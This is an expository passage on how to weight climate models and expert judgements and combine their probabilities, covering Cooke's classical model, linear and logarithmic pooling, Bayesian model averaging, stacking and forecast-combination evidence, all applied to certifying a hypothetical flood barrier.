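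This is good evidence for weighting projections of global temperature, though a simulated world may be easier for other models to predict than the real one. An average gain matters less to someone certifying a barrier, because the skill score doesn't penalise errors that could lead to a flood more heavily than errors that lead to unnecessary walls. The error in the worst case was of the kind that could lead to a flood.

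### Whether a good record carries over

Weighting models by how well they match observations of one quantity may not improve their predictions of another. McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024), in *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, weighted models by how well they reproduced past global temperatures and then examined their predictions of other quantities. Predictions of regional temperature improved in most places. Predictions of global rainfall also improved, but may have become overconfident. For regional rainfall, the gains were uneven.

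The barrier requires predictions of sea level and storm surges at one estuary. In their local detail, these are closer to regional rainfall than to global temperature. Results for rainfall do not transfer directly to the sea, but they show that the IPCC's success with temperature is no reason to assume the same weights will work for an estuary.

Christensen, Kjellström and colleagues (2010), in *Weight assignment in regional climate models*, found no compelling evidence that weighting models by performance described the average climate better than weighting them equally. They thought weighting added another layer of uncertainty, though a fairly small one for the methods they tried.

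In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (2010), Weigel, Knutti and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model of climate change to show that, compared with equal weights, wrong weights can lose more information than the best possible weights would gain. The risk is greatest when chance variation is large. They advised that equal weights may well be the better and more transparent choice for many purposes.

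Seasonal weather forecasts are a useful test of weighting because forecasters can check them every year. Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* describes a comparison of two forecasting systems using about 40 years of past forecasts. An equal mixture of the two predicted temperatures better than either did alone, and weights calculated from the full record did better still. But weights calculated from less than 20 years of data did worse than equal weights.

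Unlike seasonal forecasters, climate modellers have almost no completed forecasts to learn from, because they predict changes over many decades. Weigel adds that a process with little effect today may become important in a warmer world, and that many studies had found only a weak relation between how well a model matches the present and what it projects for the future.

Knutti, who worked on both the warning and the formula, does not see them as contradictory. The 2017 article argues that if a measure is unrelated to the prediction, the resulting weights are effectively random, and random weights change little when there are many models. It also says that returning to equal shares may be safest when nobody knows which measures matter. The argument about random weights does not hold for the barrier, which has only three models, so an irrelevant measure could easily move model C across the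 13% threshold.

### Weights after the sixth assessment

The IPCC is now preparing its seventh assessment, and researchers are still proposing different ways to weight the models from its sixth. Jiang and colleagues wanted a method that relies less on expert judgement. They used simulations from 37 models to estimate, for each model, how much the planet warms per tonne of total human carbon dioxide emissions. They then weighted the models by how well the results matched observed global temperatures from 2016 to 2024.

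Their estimate overlaps substantially with the IPCC's but has a higher average and a narrower range, so it leads to somewhat more projected warming. This does not contradict Brunner and colleagues, who compared their weighted result with the unweighted models, not with the IPCC's assessment. But it shows that weighting by observations need not favour projections of less warming, so in a guarantee it could raise or lower the risk bound.

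Jiang and colleagues report that their method was well calibrated on held-back data. But their nine-year record is very short and ended with two exceptionally warm years, which may have favoured the warmer models. They also accounted for dependence between models only by grouping runs with the same model name. Two versions of one American model, CESM2 and CESM2-WACCM, therefore count separately, although Brunner and colleagues found them very similar and note that only one component differs. The method still relies on judgement to choose the years and to define a separate model.

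### Using weights for the barrier

Knutti and colleagues ask anyone who weights models to show the unweighted results too, give physical reasons for the chosen measures, and repeat the calculation with other measures, data sets and periods. If the answer changes much, the weights are probably too aggressive. The barrier's evaluators should follow this advice. They should also fix the measures and σ_D before the verifier produces any bounds, as with the standard of evidence.

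Choosing the measures would be harder. The tide-gauge record and the satellite measurements of ice loss are good minimum tests, but neither covers the collapse of a large ice sheet. Model C might fit the tide gauges worse than A and B because it handles the shape of the estuary badly, and so lose weight for a reason unrelated to the ice. More relevant evidence would include the observed retreat rates of tall ice cliffs and sea levels in earlier warm periods. The IPCC used evidence from the distant past in this way to narrow the range of climate sensitivity. Such evidence is sparse and hard to date, and it might not distinguish between the three models.

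If it does not, the evaluators have no good reason to move far from equal shares, and the average bound of 1.93% is above the limit. Equal shares are not neutral either, as the near-copies of model A showed. The evaluators could still publish the weighted results, along with the range of verdicts that reasonable choices of measure and σ_D produce. For this barrier, that range includes both a pass and a fail, so the weights alone cannot justify a certificate.

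## Weighting experts by their record on known questions

Past observations may not show which of models A, B and C is right about the ice, but the evaluators can still ask ice experts how far the sea is likely to rise. The experts will disagree too. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to weight experts by testing them. It is called the *classical model* because of its close links to classical statistics. Despite its name, it is a procedure for combining judgements, not a world model.

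When performance weighting is applied to people, an analyst asks each expert two kinds of question. The decision depends on the answers to the *target questions*. The *calibration questions* come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. The analyst gives more weight to the target answers of experts who do well on the calibration questions.

Everyone involved accepts the scoring rule before seeing its results. Cooke calls the outcome *rational consensus*, meaning that the experts agree on how to combine their estimates, though they may still disagree about the ice.

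### Scoring an expert

For each question, an expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their estimate. An expert asked how far the sea will rise at the estuary in 20 years might answer 5, 12 and 25 centimetres. That means the expert sees a 5% chance of a rise below 5 centimetres, an even chance of more than 12, and a 5% chance of more than 25.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given the probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If those probabilities are right, about 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval over many questions, 45% in the next, and so on. The *calibration score* measures how well the actual results fit this pattern. Suppose an expert has answered *M* calibration questions, and *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares of true values that fell in each interval. The gap between the shares and the probabilities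 is

*D* = Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval adds nothing. The gap is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is then

*C* = P(χ² ≥ 2*MD*),

where χ² follows a standard statistical distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) that describes roughly how large 2*MD* becomes by chance alone. A score near zero means that results this bad would hardly ever occur if the expert's probabilities were right.

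Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, discuss two patterns of results on ten questions that show how sharply the score can fall:

| | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | 2*MD* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Cautious expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
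| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The overconfident expert's ranges should have contained nine out of ten true values, but they contained only four. The cautious expert's 0.83 is the best possible score on ten questions, because a perfect score of 1 would require half a true value to fall in an interval. A perfect score takes at least 20 questions.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges. The *information score* therefore rewards experts for committing themselves. For one question it is

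*K* = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ),

where *r*ₖ is the share of the whole scale that interval *k* covers. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, or to the true value if that lies further out, plus an extra 10% at each end. On a fixed scale from 0 to 100, the answers 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, while 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range, but the match is loose. The answers 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15 despite their wide range, because they put almost half the probability between 15 and 17. The analyst averages the scores over all the calibration questions.

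An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off α:

*w* ∝ *C* × *K* if *C* ≥ α, and *w* = 0 otherwise.

The analyst scales the weights to sum to one, then uses them to average the experts' probability distributions: *F*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₑ*F*ₑ(*x*), where *F*ₑ(*x*) is the probability that expert *e* gives to a value of *x* or less.

In theory, the cut-off ensures that experts get their best long-run score only by stating what they really believe, but the theory does not determine its value. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) describes three options. The analyst can choose the cut-off that gives the combination the highest score, which usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The analyst can also use a fixed value, such as 0.05 or 0.01, or a value so low that every expert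 gets some weight.

If the cautious and the overconfident expert are equally informative and there is no cut-off, the cautious one gets 99.8% of the weight. Doubling the overconfident expert's information score raises that expert's share to only 0.4%, and either fixed cut-off reduces it to zero. Calibration largely determines the weights because calibration scores often vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores typically vary by less than a factor of three.

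For the barrier, suppose the cautious expert gives the 5, 12 and 25 centimetres above, and the overconfident one gives 8, 10 and 14. With equal weights, the combined chance that the sea rises by more than 20 centimetres is about 12%. With performance weights, it is about 22%, almost exactly the cautious expert's own estimate.

The analyst has to average the experts' distributions, not their percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a real example. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the combined distribution had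 a median close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance.

### How well the weights have worked

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies done between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke gave each panel's combined distribution the same two scores as an individual expert and multiplied them. The product was higher with performance weights than with equal weights in all but one of the studies, and was typically 3.4 times as high.

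That test is weak because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Colson and Cooke also set the weights with about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. For a study with ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, and they averaged the results over all of them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

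The remaining advantage of performance weighting came entirely from narrower ranges. On the withheld questions, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but had lower calibration scores. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found the same pattern when they extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of the studies, but their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights.

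Cooke and colleagues regard this as a small loss in exchange for much more information. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so 0.43 is not alarming. But two or three withheld questions can reveal only severe overconfidence. The barrier's evaluators also may not want to accept even a small loss. The product of the two scores does not penalise dangerous errors more heavily than merely costly ones, and neither does the skill score that Brunner and colleagues used for climate models.

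The evidence against trusting experts on their credentials alone is much stronger. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the larger collection had calibration scores below 0.05. Combining experts helps a great deal, even without performance weights. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 combinations from 74 studies, a third of them with equal weights, and found that only 6.7% of the 222 scored below 0.05.

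A good combination still needs some good experts. Cooke's 2022 list of 58 studies includes a panel of five experts, labelled "Spain", whose combined judgments had a calibration score below 0.0001 with either kind of weight.

The differences between experts could also be luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers among its members, question by question, 1,000 times. If no expert were consistently better than the others, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Luck alone cannot explain that, though the researchers estimate that it might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where performance weights would reward luck rather than skill.

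Cooke's most recent analysis, *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), covers 40 panels with at least ten experts each. Averaging the medians of more experts weakly tended to increase the typical percentage error. Agreement among experts did not predict a panel's performance, which matches what philosophers have found about agreement between models. Cooke's advice is to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". However, a few enormous errors dominate averages of this kind, and larger panels also tended to have better calibrated members.

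### The disputes over calibration questions

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights predict anything beyond the questions used to set them. In 2008 he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be chance.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gave an example with a coin. One expert puts the probability of heads at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.2. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, and their combined probability is 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combination gives the removed tail a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head causes the same error in reverse.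 Over ten tosses, these errors make the combination look about 100 times worse than it is.

The arithmetic is right, and it explains why later tests withheld several questions at once. But it does not show that the bias was large in Clemen's 14 studies, because real experts are seldom wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions.

Cooke has also co-written much of the evidence for his own method. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tested performance weights on 62 earlier studies without Cooke's involvement and found that they did better in 45, although Mazzuchi later worked with Cooke. In 2008, Lin and Cheng found that performance weights had a significant advantage across 28 studies, but a year later they found no significant advantage across 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those produced by the standard software.

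Another objection is that ten questions are too few. Even a perfectly calibrated expert should expect, on average, only half a true value in each outer interval, and the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with so few questions. Hanea and Nane describe an expert whose score would fall from 0.83 to 0.39 if four of the medians had been exactly right, because the rule counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below. They advise against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05, and recommend at least 15 questions for a typical one-day workshop.

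Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but replies that the differences usually are large. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. That is a good reason to give the worst experts very little weight, but a much weaker reason to give nearly all the weight to an expert who scored 0.8 instead of sharing it with one who scored 0.4. The formula can favour the higher scorer this heavily when the analyst picks the highest-scoring cut-off.

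The most important objection for the barrier is that the calibration questions may not resemble the target. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions from the same field whose answers will arrive soon after the experts give theirs, and treat past results from a neighbouring field as a last resort. Sometimes nothing better exists. In a study of a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, the calibration questions had to concern the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same one. Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts carry their knowledge over to neighbouring fields. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related.

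Bolger and Rowe, long-standing critics, argued in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. Cooke's best answer is the shuffling test, which shows that good experts stay good from one calibration question to the next. But the test only compares questions with known answers, so it cannot show that the same experts are also better on the target questions, whose true answers are rarely known in time to check.

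Cooke also argues that anyone who accepts his general principles, such as neutrality and testing against data, but rejects the method should name a further principle that it violates. Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has done so. For the barrier, however, an obvious candidate is the principle that a safety guarantee should treat understating the danger as a worse error than overstating it.

### Experts in place of ice-sheet models

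The largest test of this approach on a dispute like the barrier's took place in 2018, when Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, including Cooke, asked 22 specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level (*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, 2019). They turned to experts because ice-sheet models had severe limitations. Some of the processes were poorly understood, including the collapse of tall ice cliffs, and about 25 years of satellite data were too few to separate natural variation from a lasting trend.

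The specialists attended a two-day workshop in either the United States or Britain, and both workshops used the same questions. For each of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, they gave percentiles for three processes at four dates up to 2300: snow building up, ice flowing into the sea, and meltwater running off the surface. One set of answers assumed that the world would be 2°C warmer than before industrialisation by 2100 and then stay at that temperature, and another assumed 5°C. The organisers specified temperatures instead of emissions so that disagreements about climate sensitivity would not affect the answers about ice.

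They also asked how the processes were linked. For example, if the flow of ice from Greenland turned out to be above an expert's 95th percentile, how likely was the runoff to be above its 95th percentile too? The probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but one warm century could easily increase both. A common statistical shortcut assumes that extremes are unrelated even when ordinary values rise and fall together. Including the links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The barrier's evaluators face the same issue with the surge and gate models, each of which looked harmless until the analyst replaced both.

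There were 16 calibration questions, and every expert who scored above 0.01 received some weight. The combined judgement, in centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets since 2000, was:

| Year | 2°C: median | 2°C: 90% range | 5°C: median | 5°C: 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 | 1 to 27 | 12 | 1 to 38 |
| 2100 | 26 | 3 to 81 | 51 | 7 to 178 |
| 2200 | 72 | 5 to 231 | 130 | 5 to 750 |
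| 2300 | 120 | 0 to 426 | 225 | 14 to 988 |

Total sea-level rise by 2100 under 5°C of warming exceeded two metres at the 95th percentile, once the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of glaciers were added to the ice sheets' contribution. The IPCC's 2013 report had given much lower figures for the ice sheets. Aspinall, a co-author, warned in a University of Bristol statement that looking only at the IPCC's "likely" range could mislead people about the true risks.

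The ranges had also grown since a similar exercise in 2012, although scientists had learned a lot about ice in the meantime. This may be partly because they had discovered more ways for it to collapse. The extremes came mainly from Antarctica. For 5°C of warming in 2100, Greenland accounted for about half of the average total, but only 30% of the average in the worst tenth of outcomes.

The weights appeared to make a large difference. On the calibration questions, Cooke's list gives a calibration score of 0.128 for equal weights and 0.942 for performance weights that varied from question to question. But the same questions determined the weights. Cooke and colleagues also calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these calculations, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the total weight,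 depending on which three questions were left out. They conclude that such tests can support the method in general, but not one particular set of weights.

For the 2012 panel, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did worse than equal weights on withheld questions. The best combination gave weight to only two of the ten experts. Yet according to Hanea and Nane, removing one of the unweighted experts would have cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3, because every expert's answers help set the scale. Performance weighting therefore has a weaker record on ice sheets than it does overall.

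The exercise still produced a distribution that covers several rival views of the ice, which no single model could have done, with a published account of how the organisers obtained it. A similar panel for the barrier would need to answer questions about one estuary over the next 20 years. It should answer in centimetres rather than give the probability that model C is right, because few people have used the classical model's version for yes-or-no questions, and that version needs many more calibration questions.

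### Language models and risks from AI

Cooke writes that the "expert" may be a person, a computer program or a combination, since the scores depend only on the stated percentiles and the true values. An analyst could therefore put the questions to a language model and score its answers the same way. The calibration questions would need to be chosen more carefully, because a language model may have been trained on any published answer. Questions about unpublished measurements, or about outcomes that won't be known until after the workshop, would avoid that problem.

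Copies would also be a problem, because the classical model doesn't penalize similarity, as Knutti and colleagues' formula for climate models does. If an analyst enters the same language model five times with slightly different instructions, its total weight can grow almost fivefold. Human experts also share training and literature. In his 2025 analysis, Cooke found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in where the true values fell within their distributions.

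To test experts who estimate the risk from AI itself, an analyst might ask how the next generation of models will score on a test, or how many security flaws companies will report in the next quarter. The answers arrive quickly, so the analyst could ask far more than ten calibration questions. But skill at predicting test scores may be weak evidence of skill at estimating the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe. A survey of expert opinion on AI risk offers no evidence about whose probabilities to trust unless its organisers scored the experts on known questions.

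### Rare and unprecedented events

The earlier proof for the barrier covered every rise in sea level up to 30 centimetres, so the parties still had to agree that the chance of a larger rise is at most 0.6%. Three percentiles from each expert are not enough to settle that, because the result also depends on how far the analyst extends the scale beyond the experts' answers. The cautious expert and the overconfident expert gave values between 5 and 25 centimetres, so with the standard 10% extension the scale ends at 27. The combined distribution then gives no chance of a rise above 30 centimetres, and the barrier passes. If the analyst extends the scale by 50% instead, it ends at 35 centimetres, the chance becomes 2.5%, and the barrier fails. The extension changes the result here, although Cooke is right that it usually has little effect on the experts' weights.

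The analyst could ask the experts for the 99.4th percentile directly, but could not check whether they estimate it well. If an expert were perfectly calibrated, an average of only 0.06 true values in ten questions would exceed their estimates, so the analyst would need about 167 questions to expect one.

More calibration questions would not help with an event nobody has observed, such as the collapse of a large ice sheet in a warming climate, because calibration questions need known answers. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, trace part of the uncertainty to a lack of observations that cover the full range of ice-sheet behaviour. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that it is hard to calibrate experts' judgements about unprecedented events that depend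 on poorly understood processes. It adds that physicists were overconfident even about the speed of light and the mass of the electron, which they could measure.

An expert who has predicted yearly ice loss well has shown good judgement about ice that keeps behaving much as it has in the past. The evaluators could reasonably use such a record to weight opinions about the most likely sea-level rise over the next 20 years. They would have no evidence about which experts to believe on the chance of a sudden collapse.

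## Combining the models into one probability

To reach a verdict, the barrier's evaluators need both weights and a fixed rule for combining the models' probabilities into one, which statisticians call *pooling*. The choice of rule can matter as much as the weights. If models A, B and C have equal weights, one standard rule gives a 1.93% chance of a flood and the AI fails, while another gives 0.85% and the AI passes.

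### Adding and multiplying

The *linear pool* is the weighted average used so far, Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight of model *i* and *p*ᵢ is the probability of a flood under that model. Each bound is an upper limit on one *p*ᵢ, so the weighted average of the bounds is an upper limit on the pooled probability.

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For each possible outcome, it takes the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities, and it then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the only outcomes are a flood and no flood, the pooled probability of a flood is

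Π *p*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ / (Π *p*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ + Π (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*w*ᵢ),

where Π means multiplying over all the models. For the barrier, the cube root of 0.002 × 0.006 × 0.05 is about 0.0084, and the corresponding figure for no flood is about 0.9804. Dividing 0.0084 by the sum of the two gives 0.85%.

The linear pool is more sensitive to a lone high estimate, and the logarithmic pool is more sensitive to a lone low one. If model C's bound rose from 5% to 50%, the linear pool would rise to 16.9%, but the logarithmic pool would reach only 2.2%. If model A's bound fell from 0.2% to one in a million, the linear pool would hardly change, but the logarithmic pool would drop to 0.07%. A model that ruled out floods entirely would bring the logarithmic pool to zero, whatever the other models predicted. That is a serious fault for a safety guarantee, because one overconfident team could get the barrier certified on its own.

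### Properties that separate the rules

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the many rules that statisticians had proposed. To choose a rule, theorists often decide which properties a good one should have and then work out which rules have them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains the main results of this approach.

One such property is *eventwise independence*, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the models give to that event. If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also leave a unanimous opinion unchanged. The logarithmic pool lacks it, so its result can depend on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. Suppose the evaluators split floods into those caused mainly by storm surges and those caused mainly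 by melting ice, and treat the bounds as probabilities:

| | Surge flood | Ice flood | Any flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.19% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Model B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Model C | 0.2% | 4.8% | 5% |
| Linear pool | 0.30% | 1.64% | 1.93% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.27% | 0.17% | 0.44% |

The split leaves the models' total probabilities and the linear pool unchanged, but it cuts the logarithmic pool from 0.85% to 0.44%. Dietrich and List count the linear pool's stability as a practical advantage of eventwise independence, because nobody can change the group's opinion about one event by adding others to the agenda.

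A linear pool must give each model the same weight for every event, or the pooled probabilities may not add up. So evaluators who trust model C on surges but not on ice cannot express that through the weights. They would have to combine C's surge component with another model's ice component before pooling.

A second property of some pooling rules is that they give the same answer whether a group pools its opinions before or after learning something new. Genest, McConway and Schervish studied these rules in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (1986). Suppose satellites detect a change in the ice, and all three teams agree that this change is ten times as probable if a flood is coming as if none is. The linear pool with equal weights gives 14.0% if each team updates its probability before pooling, but 16.5% if the evaluators pool first and then update. The logarithmic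 pool gives 7.9% in either order, because the evidence multiplies every model's odds of a flood by ten, which also multiplies the geometric mean of those odds by ten. In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), Genest proved that under certain conditions no other rule has this property. Dietrich and List point out that if a rule lacks it, someone who controls when information comes out can influence the result.

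This objection to the linear pool is weaker than it looks, because the two answers differ only because the weights stayed equal. Model C had predicted more floods, so it also gave the satellite finding a higher probability, and its weight should increase after the finding. If the evaluators update the weights as well as the probabilities, both orders give 16.5%.

Both kinds of average are meant for people who have the same information but interpret it differently. If each person has separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root. For example, if several experts each have their own grounds for a probability of 90%, together they have grounds for a higher one. In its simplest form, this rule would put the chance of a flood at the barrier below one in a million because it would treat the three models as separate evidence against a flood, which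 would be absurd for models that share data and code.

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as the best use of evidence. Linear pooling still seems the better of the two averages for the barrier, because a warning from a single model still influences the result, nobody can weaken that warning by redefining the outcomes, and updating the weights removes the problem with new evidence.

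### Letting the evidence set the weights

*Bayesian model averaging* is a linear pool in which each model's weight is the probability that it is the true one. The evaluators start with a *prior*, the probability they give each model before seeing the evidence. They multiply each model's prior by the probability of the evidence under that model, then rescale the results to sum to one.

Suppose the priors are equal and the evidence favours A, B and C in the ratio 5 to 4 to 1, meaning that the observations were five times as probable under A as under C, and four times as probable under B as under C. The weights become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the average is

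0.5 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.84%,

so the AI passes. If the evaluators had started with a prior of one half for C and one quarter each for A and B, the same evidence would have given 1.22% and the AI would have failed.

The weights also depend on assumptions inside each model. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a model with one unknown quantity that the data place between −1 and 1. If the model's builders allow a typical range of 100 instead of 10 before they see the data, their estimate hardly changes, but the model's weight falls roughly tenfold. A team that cautiously allows a wider range for how slippery the ground under the ice might be could therefore lose most of its influence.

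As evidence accumulates, the weights tend to concentrate on one model. If further independent pieces of evidence each favoured the barrier's models in the same ratio, the results would be:

| Pieces of evidence | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.93% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.84% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.47% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | about one in ten million | 0.24% |

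Each observation multiplies the ratio of two models' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Even a small average advantage in prediction therefore compounds, and the model that predicts best ends up with nearly all the weight. The method should behave this way if one of the models is true, but it does the same if all of them are false.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate models that are identical except that their curves are centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. None of the models is true, but the one centred on 3 is slightly closer than the one centred on 4, and each observation adds an average of 0.1 to the natural logarithm of the ratio of its weight to the other's. After 1,000 observations, the model centred on 3 has practically all the weight, although the true centre lies between 3 and 4. The barrier's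 evaluators could likewise become almost certain of model A because it predicts ordinary tides a little better than the others, even though every model is wrong about the ice.

### Choosing weights for joint predictions

*Stacking* avoids this by asking which mixture of models predicts best, instead of which model is true. The analyst leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest and records the probability it gives to the missing observation. The weights are then the ones that maximise

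(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln(Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ(*y*ᵢ)),

where *n* is the number of observations and *p*ₖ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that model *k* gave to observation *i* without having seen it. (For continuous quantities, it is a probability density.) The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. Because the formula scores the whole mixture, a model that is worse than another overall can keep some weight if it predicts well where the other fails.

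In the bell-curve example, stacking kept a combination of models and predicted better than Bayesian averaging except with very few observations. Yao and colleagues then kept the sample at 15 observations and added more and more duplicates of the model centred on 4. Bayesian averaging gave that model increasing weight and predicted worse, while stacking was essentially unaffected. Stacking would therefore help the barrier's evaluators deal with near-copies. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for statistical models that a language model has written, since there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them.

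Stacking weights are not probabilities that a model is right, so a weight of 0.1 for model C would not mean a 10% chance that C is correct. The weights can also be unstable when data are scarce. For the barrier, the main problem is that stacking chooses weights by how well they predict past observations. If the three models predict the tide gauges equally well and differ only about a future collapse of the ice, every set of weights gets the same score, so the method offers no guidance about C.

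### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists have been combining forecasts for more than 50 years and have repeatedly found that equal weights do about as well as more sophisticated ones, or better. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a simple projection of past growth, but combinations often did better. The weights in the most successful combinations, such as the plain average, changed least with the forecasts' recent performance. Stock and Watson called the success of simple combinations over sophisticated ones the *forecast combination puzzle*.

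Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, similarly found that few weighting schemes beat an equally weighted average of the forecasts for economic growth and unemployment in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The evidence for such schemes was stronger for inflation.

The usual explanation is that analysts have to estimate the best weights from limited data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that the estimated weights can be further from the true best weights than equal weights are. Sudden changes in the economy add to the problem, because weights that suited the past may not suit the future. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) therefore recommends simple averages, or weights that ignore correlations between the forecasts' errors, when historical data are scarce.

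Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that part of the puzzle comes from weak statistical tests. In simulations where the best weights were 25% and 75%, the standard test detected their advantage over equal weights less than half the time at every sample size under 1,000 observations. Better weights may therefore exist more often than the studies suggest. Frazier and colleagues recommend estimating the models and the weights together, but that is not always feasible, and it would be hard for three separately built models of an estuary. The barrier's evaluators would also have far too little relevant data to tell good weights from bad ones.

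### Trained and untrained forecasts of COVID-19

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides a more realistic test. From April 2020, many research teams sent it weekly forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead, and from July they also forecast cases. The Hub combined these forecasts into an ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared four ways of combining forecasts. The two untrained methods took the equally weighted mean and median of all the forecasts. The other two took a weighted mean and a weighted median of forecasts from the ten teams that had done best over the previous 12 weeks, giving more weight to teams with better scores. All four combined the forecasts percentile by percentile, so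 none was a linear pool. Ray and colleagues settled on these methods by May 3, 2021, then tested them on new forecasts until March 14, 2022.

During development, training had improved the forecasts of both deaths and cases. In the later test, it still improved the forecasts of deaths but worsened those of cases. The score, in weekly cases per state, penalised wide ranges as well as misses. On average, the trained mean scored about 2,000 cases worse than the untrained median, and the trained median scored about 2,400 worse.

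This happened because teams' performance changed quickly. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. The trained ensembles gave it more weight just as the wave began to subside, but it kept predicting growth and within a few weeks had the worst score. Something similar happened with another model during the Omicron wave. Deaths were easier to predict because they follow cases, so a model that had predicted them well was more likely to keep doing so.

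The Hub adopted the trained median for deaths in November 2021. After a retrospective analysis, it also capped each model's weight at 0.3 from January 2022. In Europe, however, training made the forecasts of deaths and cases worse. About half the teams there covered only a few countries, which left some countries' trained ensembles with very few forecasts.

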